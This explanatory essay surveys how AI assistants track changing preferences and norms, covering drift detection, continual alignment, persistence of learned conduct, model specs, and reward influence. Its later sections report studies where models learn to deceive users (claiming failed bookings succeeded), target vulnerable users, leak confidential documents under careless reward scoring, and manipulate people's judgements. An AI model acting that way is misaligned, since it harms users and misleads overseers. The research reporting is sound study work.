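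For example, suppose the assistant now earns an average reward of 0.2 per reply. If it restarted, it would earn nothing for 100 replies while relearning and 0.6 per reply after that. With 1,000 replies left, continuing would earn 200 and restarting would earn 540. With only 120 left, continuing would earn 24 and restarting would earn 12. In a simulated environment with abrupt changes, the algorithm restarted only after real changes and earned more than one that restarted on a schedule.

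Detection is harder when people's reactions are noisy. Suppose 80% of reactions to workload jokes are normally favourable, and the assistant checks reactions in batches of 20, assuming a change if fewer than 12 are favourable. While approval stays at 80%, about one batch in 100 will cause a false alarm. If approval drops to 40%, the assistant has a 94% chance of detecting the change in the next batch, but if it drops to 60%, the chance is only 40%. Lowering the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more changes, and larger batches would take longer to collect.

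A fall in reward also doesn't show what has changed. Cobot's average reward fell while it was learning what its keenest users liked, so an algorithm that restarted whenever rewards dropped might have thrown away what it had correctly learned about them. Asking people to repeat old comparisons would be a better test for social feedback, because their answers don't depend on how often they feel like pressing a button.

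### Asking before acting and correcting afterwards

An assistant can also let people tell it what they now want, rather than inferring changes from ratings. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) built an agent that keeps written notes about each user's preferences. The agent asks before acting if it has no relevant note, and revises its notes if the user corrects it afterwards. For example, a correction can change "Favourite drink: Coke" to "Favourite drink: Sprite" without any retraining.

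The researchers proved that an agent can't rely on asking beforehand when preferences change. Once it has a clear note, it has no reason to ask, so it may repeat the same mistake indefinitely. An agent that learns from corrections makes at most one such mistake per change, if the user always responds to the first error with the right answer. For example, if a user's preferences change three times over 1,000 clear requests, the agent makes at most three such mistakes.

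They tested this with simulated users who gave instructions to a household robot or an online shopping agent. After the agents had learned the users' preferences, the researchers changed the preferences and let the agents learn again. The table shows the share of new tasks that each agent completed correctly without feedback, before and after this change:

| Agent | Robot, before | Robot, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
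|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks beforehand | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Learns from corrections | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Does both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the robot tasks, the agent that only asked beforehand ended up worse than one with no memory. It rarely asked for clarification after the change, even though it was often wrong. It did better in the shopping tasks, but still not as well as the agents that learned from corrections.

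Written notes avoid some of the problems of discounting. They don't fade with age, so a note about funerals remains available even if nobody has mentioned a funeral for a year. They can also include context, for example that a user prefers tea when sleepy. But the researchers kept separate notes for each user, and a norm shared by a whole office doesn't belong to any one user.

The guarantee also depends on users answering accurately. Suppose a colleague prefers the joke but chooses the plain reply 20% of the time at random. An assistant that always follows the latest answer will match the next one only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while one that sticks to the colleague's usual choice will match it 80% of the time. Real users may also say nothing when the assistant makes a mistake. A sentence such as "I no longer like these jokes" is much better evidence of a change than a single thumbs-down,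 so an assistant could reasonably update at once after the sentence but wait for more evidence after the thumbs-down.

Another approach is to prepare several ways of behaving and switch between them. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, trained separate add-on modules for a language model. In their tutoring experiment, one module explained the material directly and another guided students with questions. After each student reply, a small classifier chose the next module. The tutor can change its style without further training if the student's preference changes during a conversation. The approach fitted preferences better than prompting did, but the students were simulated and another language model scored the fit. The tutor can switch only between styles it already has, so the approach wouldn't help with a norm that nobody anticipated.

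### Learning new preferences without losing old ones

Developers who update a model repeatedly also need to prevent each update from damaging what it learned before. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, describes the aim of continual alignment as a combination of two goals: satisfying current preferences and preserving earlier behaviour that people have judged to be good. In simplified form, training minimises

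current preference loss + λ × departure from earlier policies

The number λ determines how strongly the model holds on to its earlier behaviour. Some methods also replay or retrieve old preference data.

*LifeAlign* (2025), one such method, limits how much new preferences damage earlier ones and condenses what the model has learned into a long-term memory. As it learned new preferences across a sequence of tasks, it preserved earlier ones better than existing methods did. The tasks came from different domains, however, and a model can learn to write better stories without giving up what it learned about answering questions. When a norm changes, the model does have to give up the old behaviour.

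A penalty for changing can't distinguish these cases. With a large λ, the assistant may remember not to joke at funerals but also keep telling workload jokes. With a small λ, it may drop the workload jokes and start joking at funerals. To get both right, a developer has to label which old preferences still apply, or collect new feedback on a sample of them. Another unresolved problem, according to Bahrpeyma, is how the rate at which rewards adapt relates to the learner's stability.

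The system must also keep collecting feedback on behaviour it has abandoned, or it can't detect when people would welcome that behaviour again. *PREFER* (2026) tested this kind of problem with a system that summarises product reviews according to the aspects a user cares about. A simulated user's interest shifted gradually from one aspect to another. The two versions of the system both lagged behind the change, but the one that chose review excerpts partly at random recovered better. The random choices kept it from showing only what the user used to want.

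Such experiments can annoy or upset a chatbot's users. An occasional joke on a quiet afternoon is a low-risk way to find out whether their tastes have changed, but at a funeral it is better to ask whether jokes are welcome before making one.

### Tests on real, dated feedback

Many of these methods have been tested only on artificial changes. *ARF-RLHF* (2025), for instance, reports that its scoring model tracked shifting preferences, but the researchers created the shifts by feeding in biased data from a different dataset every 500 training steps. Studies of real feedback better show how quickly preference data go out of date.

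*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compared models trained on all available years with models trained only on early years, testing both on later data. For votes on Math Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about mathematics, the model trained on data up to 2019 scored 0.030 lower on a scale from 0 to 1 (uncertainty interval about 0 to 0.062). So the older votes remained useful, and part of the small gap may be due to the early model having less data. Training a third model on an equally small sample from all years would separate the effect of having less data from the effect of having older data.

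*PrefPalette* (2025) predicts which comments users prefer in 45 Reddit communities. It first estimates qualities of each comment, such as verbosity and sarcasm, then learns how much each community values them. The researchers report that its predictions held up well over time. A community's general taste may therefore last longer than its reaction to any particular joke, and so be a better guide to how it will react to new ones.

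Whether old feedback needs discounting also depends on what people were asked. The voters Chen and colleagues studied rejected both answers increasingly often, while their choices between two answers showed no trend in 2024. Pooling "both are bad" verdicts from different years therefore mixes different standards, but developers have much less reason to discard old choices between two answers.

Chen and colleagues point out that removing this drift isn't always right. A developer who wants to measure whether a model has changed should correct for people's rising standards, but one who wants to satisfy people today should have the model learn those standards. They recommend asking people both which answer is better and whether each one is acceptable, so that developers can track the two separately.

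The developer of the joking assistant can use dated feedback to choose a discount without knowing the variation budget. It could train several versions on the reactions from January to September, each with a different discount, and see which best predicts October's reactions. It should then test the winner on November's, because the winner may have done best on October's by luck. If equal weights do just as well, the old feedback is still useful. The developer should run this test separately for common and rare situations, since a discount that improves predictions about ordinary Friday jokes could worsen predictions about jokes told after bad news.

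## How long does learned conduct last when the rewards change?

Discounting old comparisons helps a system follow new preferences, but it also makes good behaviour easier to lose. Suppose colleagues have taught the joking assistant to keep confidential documents to itself. Its developer then trains it further with an automated scorer that checks only whether it did what someone asked, so handing over a confidential document on request now earns a reward. How long the assistant stays discreet depends on the persistence of that behaviour, meaning how much contrary feedback it takes to undo it.

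*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses persistence with a mathematical model of a system that must choose between completing a task and observing a rule. If the system remembers everything, a rule that people have taught it on 100 occasions takes about 100 contrary occasions to reverse, but a first violation becomes likely after 12.

### A learner that counts

One of their examples is an assistant that can either send a document, which completes the task, or withhold it, which observes a rule of conduct. On each occasion, the environment rewards one of these two actions. For each type of situation, the assistant counts how often it has arisen (n) and how often sending was the rewarded action (k). It then sends the document with probability

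f = (α + k) / (α + β + n)

The numbers α and β represent the assistant's disposition before it has any experience. They work like imaginary earlier occasions, α of which rewarded sending and β of which rewarded withholding. If both are 1, a new assistant sends the document half the time. After eight occasions, two of which rewarded sending, it does so 30% of the time (3/10).

The assistant doesn't always choose the action that has earned more rewards, and Brennan and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They imagine many copies of the same system facing the same situation in each round. One action is right for all of them, and only the copies that choose it produce new copies. Suppose sending is right in 80% of rounds. If every copy always sends, the first round in which withholding is right eliminates them all. The population grows fastest in the long run if 80% of the copies send and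 20% withhold, although a single copy then earns a reward only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), instead of the 80% it would get by always sending.

### Slow reversal, early violations

Suppose people never reward sending a confidential document, and the assistant has learned this over N occasions. It then enters a sandbox, a training environment where an automated scorer rewards sending every time. After n occasions there, it sends the document with probability

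f = (α + n) / (α + β + N + n)

The assistant's usual behaviour reverses when f reaches one half. This happens at n = N + β - α, or n = N if α and β are equal, so good conduct lasts in proportion to how long people taught it.

A first violation comes much sooner, because the assistant can leak a document while it still withholds most of them. With α and β both 1 and a large N, the probability of a leak is about 1/N on the first sandbox occasion, 2/N on the second and 3/N on the third. The first n of these add up to roughly n²/(2N), and the probability of no leak at all is about e^(-n²/(2N)). This falls to one half when

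n = √(2N ln 2) ≈ 1.18 × √N

For N = 100, the formula gives 11.8, and the exact calculation gives 12. The probability of a leak on the twelfth occasion is about 11%, but the probability of at least one leak across the twelve occasions is 52%. A developer who tested the assistant's usual behaviour would find that it still withholds nearly nine documents in ten.

The table also includes a learner with finite memory, which gives more weight to recent experience:

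| Memory | Occasions on which people taught the rule | Contrary occasions until reversal | First violation likely after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Cumulative | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Cumulative | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Finite | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Finite | Unlimited | 7 | 5 |

With cumulative memory, ten times as much teaching delays reversal tenfold but the first violation only about threefold. Brennan and colleagues show that running M copies of a model at once, as companies do, shortens the time to the first violation by a factor of about √M. If 25 copies had each learned the rule over 1,000 occasions, one of them would probably break it within 7 contrary occasions, compared with 37 for a single copy.

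The learner with finite memory keeps no counts. After each occasion, it moves its probability of sending a fixed fraction λ of the way towards the latest result:

f ← (1 - λ) × f + λ × x

Here x is 1 if the environment rewarded sending and 0 if it rewarded withholding. With λ = 0.1, this is the same kind of correction as in the earlier Q-learning examples. Even if the learner enters the sandbox with no inclination to send, f equals 1 - 0.9ⁿ after n occasions. After 7 occasions f is about 0.52, so the learner's behaviour reverses within 7 occasions, however long people taught it.

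### The same memory preserves outdated conduct

Neither formula accounts for why rewards change. Careless scoring and a change in the community's views have the same effect on the learner, so a memory that resists one also resists the other.

Suppose the joking assistant gets one reaction a week to a workload joke. Staff have rewarded the jokes for 100 weeks, but after the company announces redundancies, they reward only plain replies. With cumulative memory, the assistant would keep favouring jokes for nearly two more years. With finite memory, it would switch within 7 weeks, but 7 weeks of reactions from one irritable colleague would also make it switch.

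Bad habits also last. If the assistant starts in the sandbox, it needs about 100 occasions with people to reverse what it learned in 100 occasions there.

Brennan and colleagues therefore conclude that recency weighting is better when the rewards can change, and that cumulative memory, which counts everything, is better when they can't. They also prove that cumulative memory performs nearly as well as the best fixed policy on any sequence of rewards. This doesn't mean that it adapts well to change, because the fixed policy that is best on average may not suit any single period.

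A learner with finite memory keeps behaving well only as long as it keeps returning to people who reward good conduct. Occasional returns may not be enough. If a random 90% of its experience comes from the sandbox, its probability of sending the document will average 90% in the long run.

A developer can avoid part of the dilemma by controlling where rewards come from. Brennan and colleagues recommend that later training also reward good conduct or leave the system's conduct unchanged. Either approach would protect the assistant's discretion from the scorer without requiring the assistant to retain earlier learning for long. But the developer would still have to decide whether the assistant should follow a change in people's own reactions.

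### Small neural networks

Neural networks don't keep explicit counts, so Brennan and colleagues tested whether they behave similarly. They trained small networks for 20,000 rounds across 144 simulated situations, or about 139 rounds per situation. In 60 of these situations, simulated people never rewarded the task. The networks then spent 3,000 rounds in a sandbox, or about 21 per situation.

Some networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward. Others used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that makes an action more likely after it has earned a reward. The researchers also varied the networks' memory. With replay, a network kept training on samples from its whole history, whereas without replay it used only the latest observation. The table shows how often the networks broke the rule in the 60 situations:

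| Training | Replay | Violations in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting rewards | Yes | 12% after 21 occasions per situation |
| Predicting rewards | No | More than 97% after 3.5 occasions |
| REINFORCE | Yes | Practically none |
| REINFORCE | No | 100% after 10 occasions |

The prediction network with replay behaved much like the counting learner, for which the formula gives 14%. In both types of training, networks kept the rule with replay and lost it almost completely without it.

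The REINFORCE network with replay was less reliable in unfamiliar situations, although it looks safest in the table. Before the sandbox, the researchers tested the networks on tasks worth up to twice as much as any they had met in training. At the highest value, the REINFORCE network with replay broke the rule 69% of the time, compared with 9% for the prediction network with replay. Conduct that resists further training may therefore still fail when a task is worth more than any met in training.

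Replay also preserved bad conduct. After 2,000 rounds in the sandbox and then 20,000 rounds of simulated human rewards, the prediction network with replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time. Without replay, the same network's rate of rule-breaking fell below 10% within about 30 rounds of simulated human rewards.

### How far the model applies

Unlike a language model, the counting learner keeps separate records for each situation, so a bad lesson about one kind of document can't affect how it handles another. Brennan and colleagues cite research in which models trained to exploit coding tests later misbehaved in unrelated safety tests. A language model's conduct could therefore erode in a situation where it has received no contrary feedback. Sharing experience across situations also has an advantage in new situations, where a learner with separate counts has to fall back on its starting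 disposition.

The early first violation also depends on the assumption that copies choosing the unrewarded action leave no successors. Suppose instead that copies that wrongly withhold a document still produce half as many successors as those that send it. The population then grows fastest if every copy withholds the document unless sending is right more than half the time. A learner following this rule would not leak anything until its estimate of how often sending is right passed one half. After 100 lessons from people, that would take more than 100 contrary occasions instead of 12.

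Language models choose their words partly at random, so a rarely chosen action can still occur. But training a model to maximise a learned reward doesn't generally make its probability of taking each action match how often people have rewarded that action.

Brennan and colleagues have no evidence yet from language models. They propose training an open-weight model on human evaluations and then in a sandbox, and also in the reverse order, with and without replay. Researchers would measure how much contrary training it takes to reverse the model's behaviour and record when the first violation occurs. Until someone runs this experiment, the figures of 100 and 12 are predictions about an idealised learner.

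### When preference training barely changes values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how language models' stances on contested topics change during training. They used two models from the Llama 3 family (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two from Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion). They first fine-tuned each model on example answers, either from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, or from Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers. They then trained the models on two common preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF.

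At intervals, the researchers asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

The example answers changed the models' stances early and sometimes strongly. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca made it more supportive. These changes reflected the data, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

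Preference training changed stances much less. For three topics, Bhatia and colleagues report how training on UltraFeedback with three algorithms changed the probability of each stance. Most changes were no larger than 0.13, but the largest, for the support stance on climate change, was 0.27, so their phrase "minimal to no value drift" is a slight overstatement.

This apparently strong persistence was barely tested, because the preference data hardly contradicted what the models had already learned. The preferred and rejected answers usually took a similar stance and differed mainly in style, such as tone and length. In Brennan and colleagues' terms, the models had received few contrary lessons.

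Bhatia and colleagues tested this explanation by creating 9,453 prompts with two answers each, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They marked all the supporting answers as preferred in one version of the data and all the opposing answers in the other. The results for immigration, again with the smaller Llama model, depended on the algorithm:

- PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm often used in RLHF, changed the probability of support by 0.02 or less. Weakening its penalty for departing from the starting model allowed larger changes.
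- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raised the probability of support by 0.53 when supporting answers were preferred. When opposing answers were preferred, it moved the model only part of the way, because the model had rarely opposed immigration before.
- SimPO, a variant of DPO that compares answers without referring to a starting model, raised support by only 0.15. Its corrections shrink once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin.

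Learned behaviour can last because the later data contains no feedback against it, or because the algorithm keeps the model close to its starting point, rather than because of how much earlier teaching there was. A developer who sees no change after an update therefore can't assume that the behaviour would withstand data that opposed it.

Stances on immigration also differ from social conduct. The preferred and rejected answers differed mostly in style, so the same datasets might change how warmly a model speaks or how often it jokes without changing its political stances. Bhatia and colleagues did not measure this.

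### Fixing some rules in advance

If every learned rule can erode, a developer may prefer to fix the most important ones. Brennan and colleagues treat a fixed rule as an extreme starting disposition. A developer who believes that people will never reward sending a confidential document can set β to 10,000, as if the assistant had already seen 10,000 occasions that rewarded withholding. An infinite β is a prohibition that no experience can change.

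The table shows what a stronger starting disposition achieves if the developer is right. The second column covers 139 occasions on which people reward only withholding. The last two show what happens if the assistant enters the sandbox after 100 such occasions:

| β | Expected violations | Contrary occasions until reversal | First violation likely after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 100 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 199 | 17 |
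| 10,000 | 0.014 | 10,099 | 119 |
| Infinite (prohibition) | 0 | Never | Never |

For a single assistant, a β of 10,000 is almost as good as a prohibition. For 100 copies, the probability that none commits a violation over the 139 occasions is only 25%. If one leak would force the company to withdraw the assistant, only the prohibition is safe.

But the developer may be wrong, and people may reward sending the document 5% of the time, perhaps because some documents marked confidential are already public. In that case, after 1,000 occasions, an assistant that started with a β of 1 would send the document about 5% of the time, as it should. With a β of 10,000 it would send it only about 0.5% of the time, and with a prohibition it would never send it.

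In Brennan and colleagues' model, a mistaken prohibition eliminates the whole population after 20 occasions on average, because no copy takes the forbidden action the first time people reward it. This result again depends on the assumption that unrewarded copies leave no successors. In practice, a hotel whose assistant never jokes at funerals will only disappoint the occasional family that wanted a funny story.

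A prohibition can become more harmful as norms change. For example, an assistant with a fixed rule from twenty years ago about listening to music on headphones would now be too strict in most societies, and feedback could not correct it.

Brennan and colleagues recommend choosing between learning and prohibition according to how much harm a violation would do and how sure the designer is of the rule. They also recommend limiting prohibitions to specific situations. By these criteria, a ban on revealing a colleague's medical records is a better candidate for a fixed rule than a ban on workload jokes, which is not a good candidate because the jokes do less harm and opinions about them may change again.

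A language model may still, with some probability, do something a developer has told it never to do, so a written instruction is not a prohibition in this sense.

### How developers revise written standards

AI companies now write down how they want their models to behave, which lets them change that behaviour deliberately. OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024 (*Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024) and has revised it repeatedly since. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which they can. Most hard rules concern serious harm, while defaults cover matters such as tone.

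In a revision on 27 October 2025, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties", according to its *Model Release Notes*. Under it, OpenAI's models should support people's connections to the wider world, even if someone sees the assistant as a companion, and avoid language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. OpenAI gave the section its highest level of authority, so users can't switch it off.

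OpenAI had already changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October. Search Engine Journal reports that, by the company's own evaluations, the new model gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the desired behaviour.

This case shows why a developer might not want a model to learn everything from users' reactions. Many users protested when OpenAI removed the warmer GPT-4o, so a model trained only on users' approval might learn to encourage attachment. A hard rule can help prevent this, but it also overrides the wishes of users who want a closer relationship and believe it does them good.

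A year later, OpenAI gave its models more discretion in other areas. In the 29 October 2026 version of its Model Spec, it removed most of its detailed guidance on style and made following relevant social norms a default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A general default needs less rewriting when manners change, but it depends on the model knowing the current norms, and models' descriptions of societies often lag behind the latest surveys. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, nevertheless judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

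Anthropic has also moved away from detailed rules. It published the first constitution for its Claude models in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026. A main reason was that Claude struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). The new constitution gives Anthropic's reasons for the behaviour it wants. It keeps some absolute limits, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons, as Azar (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*.

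Revising OpenAI's Model Spec doesn't by itself change a model. OpenAI aims for the Spec to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead, and acknowledges that training may lag behind. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o complied with the Spec in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The comparison slightly favours newer models, because OpenAI tested the older ones against rules written after their release. A model's compliance can therefore fall when the standard changes, even if its behaviour stays the same.

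Written standards can speed up a reversal because a developer doesn't have to wait for users to supply contrary feedback. Anthropic, for example, uses its constitution to generate synthetic training data and to rank responses. If Bhatia and colleagues' results carry over to larger models, new example answers should be particularly effective. However, the company then decides which norms have changed, and it may judge this differently from the people who use the model.

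Traces of the old conduct may also remain long after the usual behaviour has changed. If the counting learner has practised an old habit 100 times, practising a new one 100 times makes the two equally likely, but reducing the old habit's probability to 1% takes about 10,000 repetitions. After revising a rule, a developer should therefore repeat the same test many times, because a handful of good answers can't rule out a habit that returns once in fifty conversations.

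## What if the system changes the people who judge it?

When redundancies turn the staff against workload jokes, the joking assistant can win back their approval only by changing its own behaviour. But if its replies also affect what people want, it can instead make them easier to please. Reinforcement learning rewards both in the same way, so a system can learn to influence its judges even if nobody intended it to. Following recent feedback closely doesn't prevent this, because the system has had the most time to influence the most recent judgements.

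### A reward function that the system can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes this situation with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). It has the following parts:

- a set of states, S, and a set of actions, A, as in an ordinary Markov decision process;
- a set of cognitive states, Θ, where each cognitive state θ covers everything that affects a person's judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions;
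- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state;
- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state after an action.

An action can therefore change the reward function used to evaluate the next action. Designers could restore a single, stationary reward function by including θ in the state, but they would still have to decide which of the person's judgements should count.

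Suppose a colleague has ten questions for the assistant and values a careful explanation at 1 and a joke at 0, so ten explanations earn 10. The assistant could instead use its first reply to joke about how tedious explanations are. That reply earns 0, but it persuades the colleague to value each later joke at 2 and each explanation at 0, so nine more jokes earn 18.

The ten jokes are worth nothing by the colleague's original judgement but 20 by the new one, because the colleague now approves of the first joke too. The developer sees the average reward rise from 1 to 1.8 per reply and may conclude that the assistant has improved.

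Over n questions, explaining gives a total reward of n and influencing gives 2(n - 1), so the two are equal for two questions and influencing gives more from the third onward. The researchers prove a more general result for DR-MDPs with two reward functions and an influence that can't be undone. If the long-run average reward after the influence is higher than any policy could get without it, influencing the person is optimal for a system that plans far enough ahead.

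They call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every judgement the person could come to have. The example is ambiguous because explaining is best by the original judgement and joking by the new one.

### Which judgement should count?

The researchers compare eight objectives that a designer could choose. The table applies them to the ten questions, assuming that the colleague would not have changed without the assistant and that doing nothing earns 0:

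| What counts | Plan it favours | Influence it rewards or growth it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The person's current judgement at each step | Influencing, 18 to 10 | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Their final judgement of everything | Influencing, 20 to 10 | Rewards any change that people approve of once it has happened |
| Their initial judgement | Explaining, 10 to 0 | Blocks later changes of mind, including well-founded ones |
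| The judgement they would have had without the system | Explaining, 10 to 0 | Gives no credit for helping people develop further than they would have alone |
| Their current judgement, with all influence forbidden | Explaining | Blocks teaching along with manipulation |
| Their current judgement of the next step only | Explaining, 1 to 0 | Rewards quick gains with hidden costs, and prevents planning |
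| One privileged judgement that the designer picks | Depends on the choice | Depends on the designer knowing which judgement is right |
| Every possible judgement, none of which may rate the system worse than doing nothing | Allows either | Often allows only inaction |

Some existing methods resemble the two objectives that favour influence. A recommender system that learns from clicks uses the user's judgement at the moment of each click. In RLHF, people compare responses after reading them, so a response that flatters or misleads its reader can affect how that reader judges it.

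Judging the system by people's initial preference can lock them into it, although this seems safer. In one of the researchers' examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. If a developer trains the reward model after Bob's conversion, the system will keep him converted and will persuade him again if he starts to have doubts. Retraining may not help, because the converted Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories.

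Judging a system by a person's initial preference can also reward it for changing that person. Another example is Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

Making the system look only one step ahead removes the incentive in the colleague's case, but not in every case. A misleading headline gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

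The last objective in the table is the researchers' own proposal. It considers only policies that are no worse than inaction by every judgement, and picks one that can't be made better by one judgement without becoming worse by another. This protects people from harm but not from missing out. The ten jokes pass the test because they score 0 by the colleague's original judgement, the same as having no assistant. If the colleague had considered the first joke harmful and rated it at -1, the jokes would fail.

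The researchers conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no straightforward solution. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a theory of which preferences count when a person changes.

### Training on simulated users

Five months before OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a language model learns when developers train it directly on users' approval. The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, with other language models playing the users.

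The simulated users discussed personal problems, tried to make bookings, asked for advice on risky choices or raised political questions. The researchers created 28 versions of these situations, with 128,000 starting points. In each round, the model talked to the users, received ratings equivalent to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and trained on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. The rounds continued until the ratings stopped improving.

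Within a few rounds, the model learned to support harmful plans, play down risks and claim that failed bookings had succeeded. In the conversations about personal problems, it learned to do this even when only a vulnerable 2% of users rewarded it, and it behaved well towards everyone else. This is hard to spot, because a developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user (0.98⁵⁰).

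The obvious remedies worked poorly. Raising the share of safety examples in the training data to as much as 75% did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some situations. In the booking task, this stopped the false claims, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

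Most of these simulated users were ready to reward bad behaviour from the start, so the model was exploiting their judgement more than changing it. The advice task comes closer to a DR-MDP, because the model's reply affected whether users took a risky action, which affected their later ratings. But the researchers arranged for the action to turn out well, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

The experiments also provide little evidence on whether planning further ahead makes influence worse. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase noticeably. They found similar problems in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, all much weaker than the models of 2026.

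### Can chatbots change real people's judgements?

A system can raise its reward by influencing people only if they can be influenced. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral actions were on a nine-point scale. In one case, a manager promoted a relative who had performed poorly. For four of the cases, people then discussed the case with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and for four others they talked to a control chatbot about non-moral topics.

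When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 two weeks later. When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and then to 4.67. People found the two chatbots equally convincing, which suggests they did not notice the attempt to persuade them.

However, the chatbot always argued for leniency after a high rating and for strictness after a low one. Extreme ratings tend to become more moderate the second time anyway, so some of the change may not have come from the chatbot. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. The control ratings stayed the same on average, but that average was about 5.4, near the middle of the scale, where rises and falls can cancel out. Choosing the direction of the argument at random for every case would settle the question. The chatbot was also following instructions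 to persuade, so the study doesn't show that training on approval would produce such persuasion.

Chatbots may also change what people expect from each other. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 592 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one expected that being understood by a friend, partner or relative would take more effort, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also felt less need to discuss the situation further.

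In the three-week trial, people who used the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot. Among those who used the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13. The sycophantic chatbot's users did not spend measurably less time with others, so it seems to have changed how they judged their relationships rather than how much they socialised.

People may want a system that has this effect. In another experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They chose after short conversations, so long use probably didn't cause this preference. But a developer who trained a model on such choices would make it more sycophantic, and the model could then affect what its users expect of others.

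### Feedback loops and lock-in

Influence can also spread through a community when a system and the people around it learn from each other. Suppose several colleagues tell the assistant that workload jokes are probably fine, and the assistant then reports that people here consider them fine. Each colleague becomes more confident because they take this as independent confirmation, although it partly repeats their own opinion. The assistant then learns from their increased confidence.

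Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, analyse this double counting mathematically. In their model, N - 1 people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. The people make their own observations and listen to the AI, but not to each other. The system gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the system's opinion a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as their own. What happens depends on the product

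(N - 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

This product is the factor by which an opinion grows or shrinks on each round trip from the people to the system and back. After 20 round trips, an opinion fades to 12% of its original strength if the factor is 0.9, and grows to 6.7 times that strength if it is 1.1. New observations accumulate only at a steady rate, so they can't keep up with an opinion that grows exponentially. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone converges on the truth if the product is at most 1, and that nobody does if it is greater. With 100 people, weights of 0.1 are enough for the product to reach 1.

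The proof is about a quantity that has a true value, and a norm may not have one. But the same loop could make a community more certain of its current norm than its members' independent opinions justify, and so less responsive to anyone who objects.

To see whether the effect appears in ordinary language, the researchers had 100 copies of a small language model play people with opinions taken from a Reddit forum. They repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the copies' own opinions. On all four topics, the copies converged on a view near one extreme. Language models told to trust an authority may conform more easily than people do.

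The evidence from real use is mixed. Qiu and colleagues examined 837,989 conversations from WildChat and measured the variety of users' messages that touched on morality, politics or religion. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. Among the most active users, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers are not certain what caused the drops. Messages also reflect what people use a chatbot for, which may change while their views stay the same.

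A system can hold norms back even if it only tries to reflect its user's own values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a user whose values follow changing norms, and a personal assistant that follows the user. At each step, the values change as follows:

- change in the user's values = α × (assistant's picture of the user - user's values) + w × (current norm - user's values)
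- change in the assistant's picture = λ × (user's values - assistant's picture)

The number α is the assistant's influence on the user, w is how quickly the user adapts to the norm, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture. If the norm moves at a constant speed, the user ends up behind it by

(α + λ) / (λ × w) steps

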